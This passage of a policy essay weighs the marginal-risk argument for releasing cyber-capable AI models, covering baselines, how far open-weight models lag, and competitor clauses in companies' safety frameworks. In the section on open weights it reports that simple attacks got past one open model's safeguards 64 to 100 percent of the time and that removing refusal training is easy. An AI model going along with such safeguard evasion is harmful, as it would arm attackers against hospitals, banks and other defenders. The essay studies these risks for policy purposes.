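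The argument works only if attackers would switch to the other model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), lists three conditions for this: attackers must know about the other model, be able to move to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both models together. The brief describes the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. If attackers responsible for 80% of the harm know about the open model, and three-quarters of them can run it, only 60% of the harm would happen anyway. The restriction would then prevent $1.2 billion of harm, well above its cost.

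Price is unlikely to keep many attackers from switching. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones, its 32-step attack, cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resembled. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer ranges cost about $42.

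The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls the marginal-risk argument an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It asks readers to imagine a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison fits accidents well, because a second careless laboratory would almost double the danger. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a second model of equal ability doesn't double the amount of ransomware if the same gangs choose between the two.

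### The baseline decides the answer

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two meanings of marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

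The choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose that cybercrime would cost $500 billion a year without AI, $530 billion with the current open models, $536 billion with those models and the best rival's public service, and $540 billion after the developer's new release. The developer's limit is $5 billion of added harm. The release is within that limit if the baseline includes the rival's service, because it adds $4 billion. It exceeds the limit if the baseline includes only open models, where it adds $10 billion, or no AI at all, where the increase is $40 billion.

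| Baseline | Added harm | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $40 billion | Reject | Blames the new model for harm that others already cause |
| Current open models | $10 billion | Reject | Grows laxer whenever someone publishes stronger weights |
| Best rival | $4 billion | Accept | Lets the least careful company set the standard |

A fair comparison with a rival model has to include the rival's safeguards. If only 200 vetted organizations can use a model, it gives ordinary criminals very little, however capable it is, so its existence doesn't justify releasing the same capability to the public.

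The main objection to post-AI baselines is that small increases in risk add up. Five successive releases that each raise the total risk by 10% would together raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A company that permits any release adding less than 15% to existing risk would approve all five. Measured against a world without AI, the same 15% limit would stop the second release, which would bring the total increase to 21%. If the risk were all cybercrime, the five releases would raise its yearly cost from $500 billion to about $805 billion. The first would add $50 billion and the last $73 billion, though companies would report each as a 10% increase.

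The result is the same if the five releases come from two rivals that keep overtaking each other, and each can correctly say that it added only a little to what the other had done. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* goes further and calls it inappropriate to compare a new model with every available one, because dangerous models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread.

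That seems too strict for a decision about one release. If the total has already risen by 61%, a sixth developer that withholds a model no more capable than the others may prevent almost no harm and still deprive defenders of a tool. The pre-AI figure is useful for judging whether the industry as a whole has made cybercrime intolerably worse. Developers should report both figures, and governments should act on the total increase since before AI. Alaga and Chen similarly ask developers to state their baseline and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

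### How far open models trail

AISI's July 2026 comparison remains the most detailed public measurement for cyber. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, plus ten runs of The Last Ones. The table adds AISI's December result and an estimate by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Closed models of similar ability | Test | Lag |
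|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | The closed frontier | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
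| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Three newer ranges with stronger defenses | About 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but that estimate covered several fields besides cyber. On The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not a leading cyber model even when new. An open model that is close behind on short tasks can therefore be much further behind on long attacks. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

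How capable GLM-5.3 appears depends on the measure. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic presented it as the arrival of models similar to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index places it level with closed models from mid-March or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both descriptions may be reasonable, because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits but may do so less reliably or on fewer targets than Mythos Preview.

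Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that open models have caught up with the closed models of spring and early summer, but newer closed models have since moved ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, describes this range as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

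### What a few months are worth

A lag of four to seven months limits how long a restriction remains useful. By December, withholding Mythos 5 prevented much less harm than it had in June, while withholding Astra's advanced cyber functions still kept criminals from capabilities they couldn't download. A developer should set a date for reviewing each restriction and lift the parts that no longer prevent much harm. Before lifting anything, it should check more than one kind of test, since Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once but built no complete exploits on ExploitBench.

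Closed models' lead over open models has shrunk in months, but not necessarily in ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a lead of 6 to 10 months meant closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, so a lead of 4 to 7 months meant tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that attackers who rely on open models are about as far behind in ability as they were a year ago.

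Defenders still lose from the change, because installing patches takes calendar time. In the earlier head-start model with a fifth of devices never patched, shortening the lead from ten months to four raises the share of devices left exposed from 23% to 41%. AISI also warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched it, at least on the ranges.

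### A stricter test for open weights

A developer that offers a model through its own service can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. A published model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of their cyber tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

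Publishing a model also makes a forecasting mistake much more expensive, because the developer can't withdraw the model when it realizes the mistake. Suppose free access to a new ability adds $1 billion of harm a month, and a developer expects a rival to publish an equal model in five months. The developer would expect publishing now to add $5 billion of harm. If the rival takes a year instead, publishing adds $12 billion.

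Once a model's weights are openly released, other developers can also relax their own safeguards on the same ability if they use a post-AI baseline, which counts what existing models can already do. The harm from the first open model at a new capability level therefore includes some of the harm from those relaxed safeguards. A second open model at that level adds much less, so the strictest test should apply to the developer that would release first.

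Under a stricter test, the developer would measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed and the best available attack tools, and would allow for better tools later. It would compare the model with existing open models rather than with closed ones that have safeguards. It would also require a larger safety margin than for a hosted service, because it could not correct a mistake after release.

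### The case for publishing anyway

Open models have advantages for defenders that a hosted service can't easily match. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines, keep its code private, adapt the model to its own systems and pay only for computing. No supplier can change or withdraw the model, so a security team with its own copy would have kept working when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Outside researchers, including AISI's staff, also need the weights for some safety research.

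Saxe thinks American companies are abandoning the market for advanced open models to Chinese companies. He imagines a future in which 80% of the AI used in liberal democracies is under China's indirect control and runs commands on everyone's servers. He concedes that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but believes that relying on Chinese models for essential systems would be much more dangerous.

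The 80% figure is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and a Chinese company can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's hardware. The weights could still contain hidden behavior that is very hard to find, so the worry is reasonable. But Saxe's goal is American open models good enough that people choose them, and they don't have to be the best at hacking for that. An American developer could publish models that match the cyber ability of existing open ones without exceeding it. This would provide most of the independence Saxe wants and add little to what attackers can already download. Matching that ability precisely would be hard, since a model's skill at attacking software comes largely from its general programming skill, and a series of near-matches could gradually raise the cyber ability of open models.

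Defenders who need more capability than the best open models offer would still depend on trusted access. For those who can't send their code outside their organization, a developer could install a restricted model on their premises, though that would increase the risk of the model being stolen.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies have written the marginal-risk argument into their rules. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft's framework considered how much capability a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker protection of a model's weights if similarly capable models with weaker security were publicly available.

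Under Meta's version, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model." If two companies have equally dangerous models, the scenario could occur with either one, so, oddly, neither model would reach the threshold.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has the most detailed clause on this. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

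These conditions are better than none, but they permit a lot. OpenAI would need very few safeguards to be more protective than a model that refuses nothing. The framework's threshold for severe harm is also so high that OpenAI could add several billion dollars of ransomware losses and still satisfy the condition about overall risk. Public announcement is the most useful safeguard in the clause because it would at least let outsiders object.

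Anthropic's position has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. That 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the rewrite described earlier by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

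The 2026 policy has some protections against abuse of this reasoning. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report, which has to compare the company with its competitors. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. An appendix commits the company to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all relevant competitors have stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the appendix. But version 3.0 judges whether a model is "highly capable" by how much it could speed up AI research, and the policy has no cyber threshold, so these promises do little to limit cyber misuse.

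All such clauses require a company to judge its competitors accurately. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic was unsure in 2025 whether its own Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and that a company can see even less of a rival's model. If the rival hosts its model, it may have monitoring that outsiders can't observe. Open-weight models are easier to judge because anyone can test them and their built-in refusals. But a company that wants to sell a product has a motive to think its rival's safeguards are weak, so it would be sensible to let companies cite only open models that an independent body has tested.

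### The race, and proposals for a common minimum

Even accurate judgments of added risk could start a race to weaken safeguards. Suppose one company stops screening requests for exploits. Its rivals lose customers to it, find that attackers now have an alternative, and relax their own screening. Each change adds little risk by itself, but together they give attackers more and better models with less monitoring. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

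Courts may not excuse a developer because other models already offer the same capability. The brief gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable. Whether courts would treat AI developers the same way is untested. The EU's code of practice appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own models' weights, but it is less clear whether they can also do this when choosing safeguards against misuse.

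Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, measured the same way, so that auditors can compare results and no company gains by choosing an easier test. Any company could still be stricter. Their trigger, completion of The Last Ones, is one candidate. They think companies could agree most easily on something close to OpenAI's High level, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same amount of harm. Agreement at the Critical level isn't yet possible, since neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent. The minimum would also need an oversight body with the power to audit and penalize companies.

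A national minimum wouldn't cover the companies that currently matter most to this problem, since Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonize their rules, including the standard of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Saxe considers that hopeless, given how badly the United States and China have cooperated on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. He may be right about a treaty to stop the spread of these abilities altogether. But a narrower agreement, such as one to test models for cyber ability and warn software makers before publishing the weights, would require much less of both governments, and both have hospitals and banks to protect.

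A minimum standard that covered only American and European companies would still prevent them from using one another as an excuse for weaker controls. It would need a rule for when a company outside the agreement publishes a stronger model. A regulator could test that model and then relax specific controls for every company at once, such as by letting public models find the kinds of flaws that the open model already finds. Companies would still monitor accounts and block the most dangerous exploits. Defenders would regain tools that it no longer makes sense to withhold, and no developer would have to decide alone whether its competitors' behavior justified relaxing its own controls.
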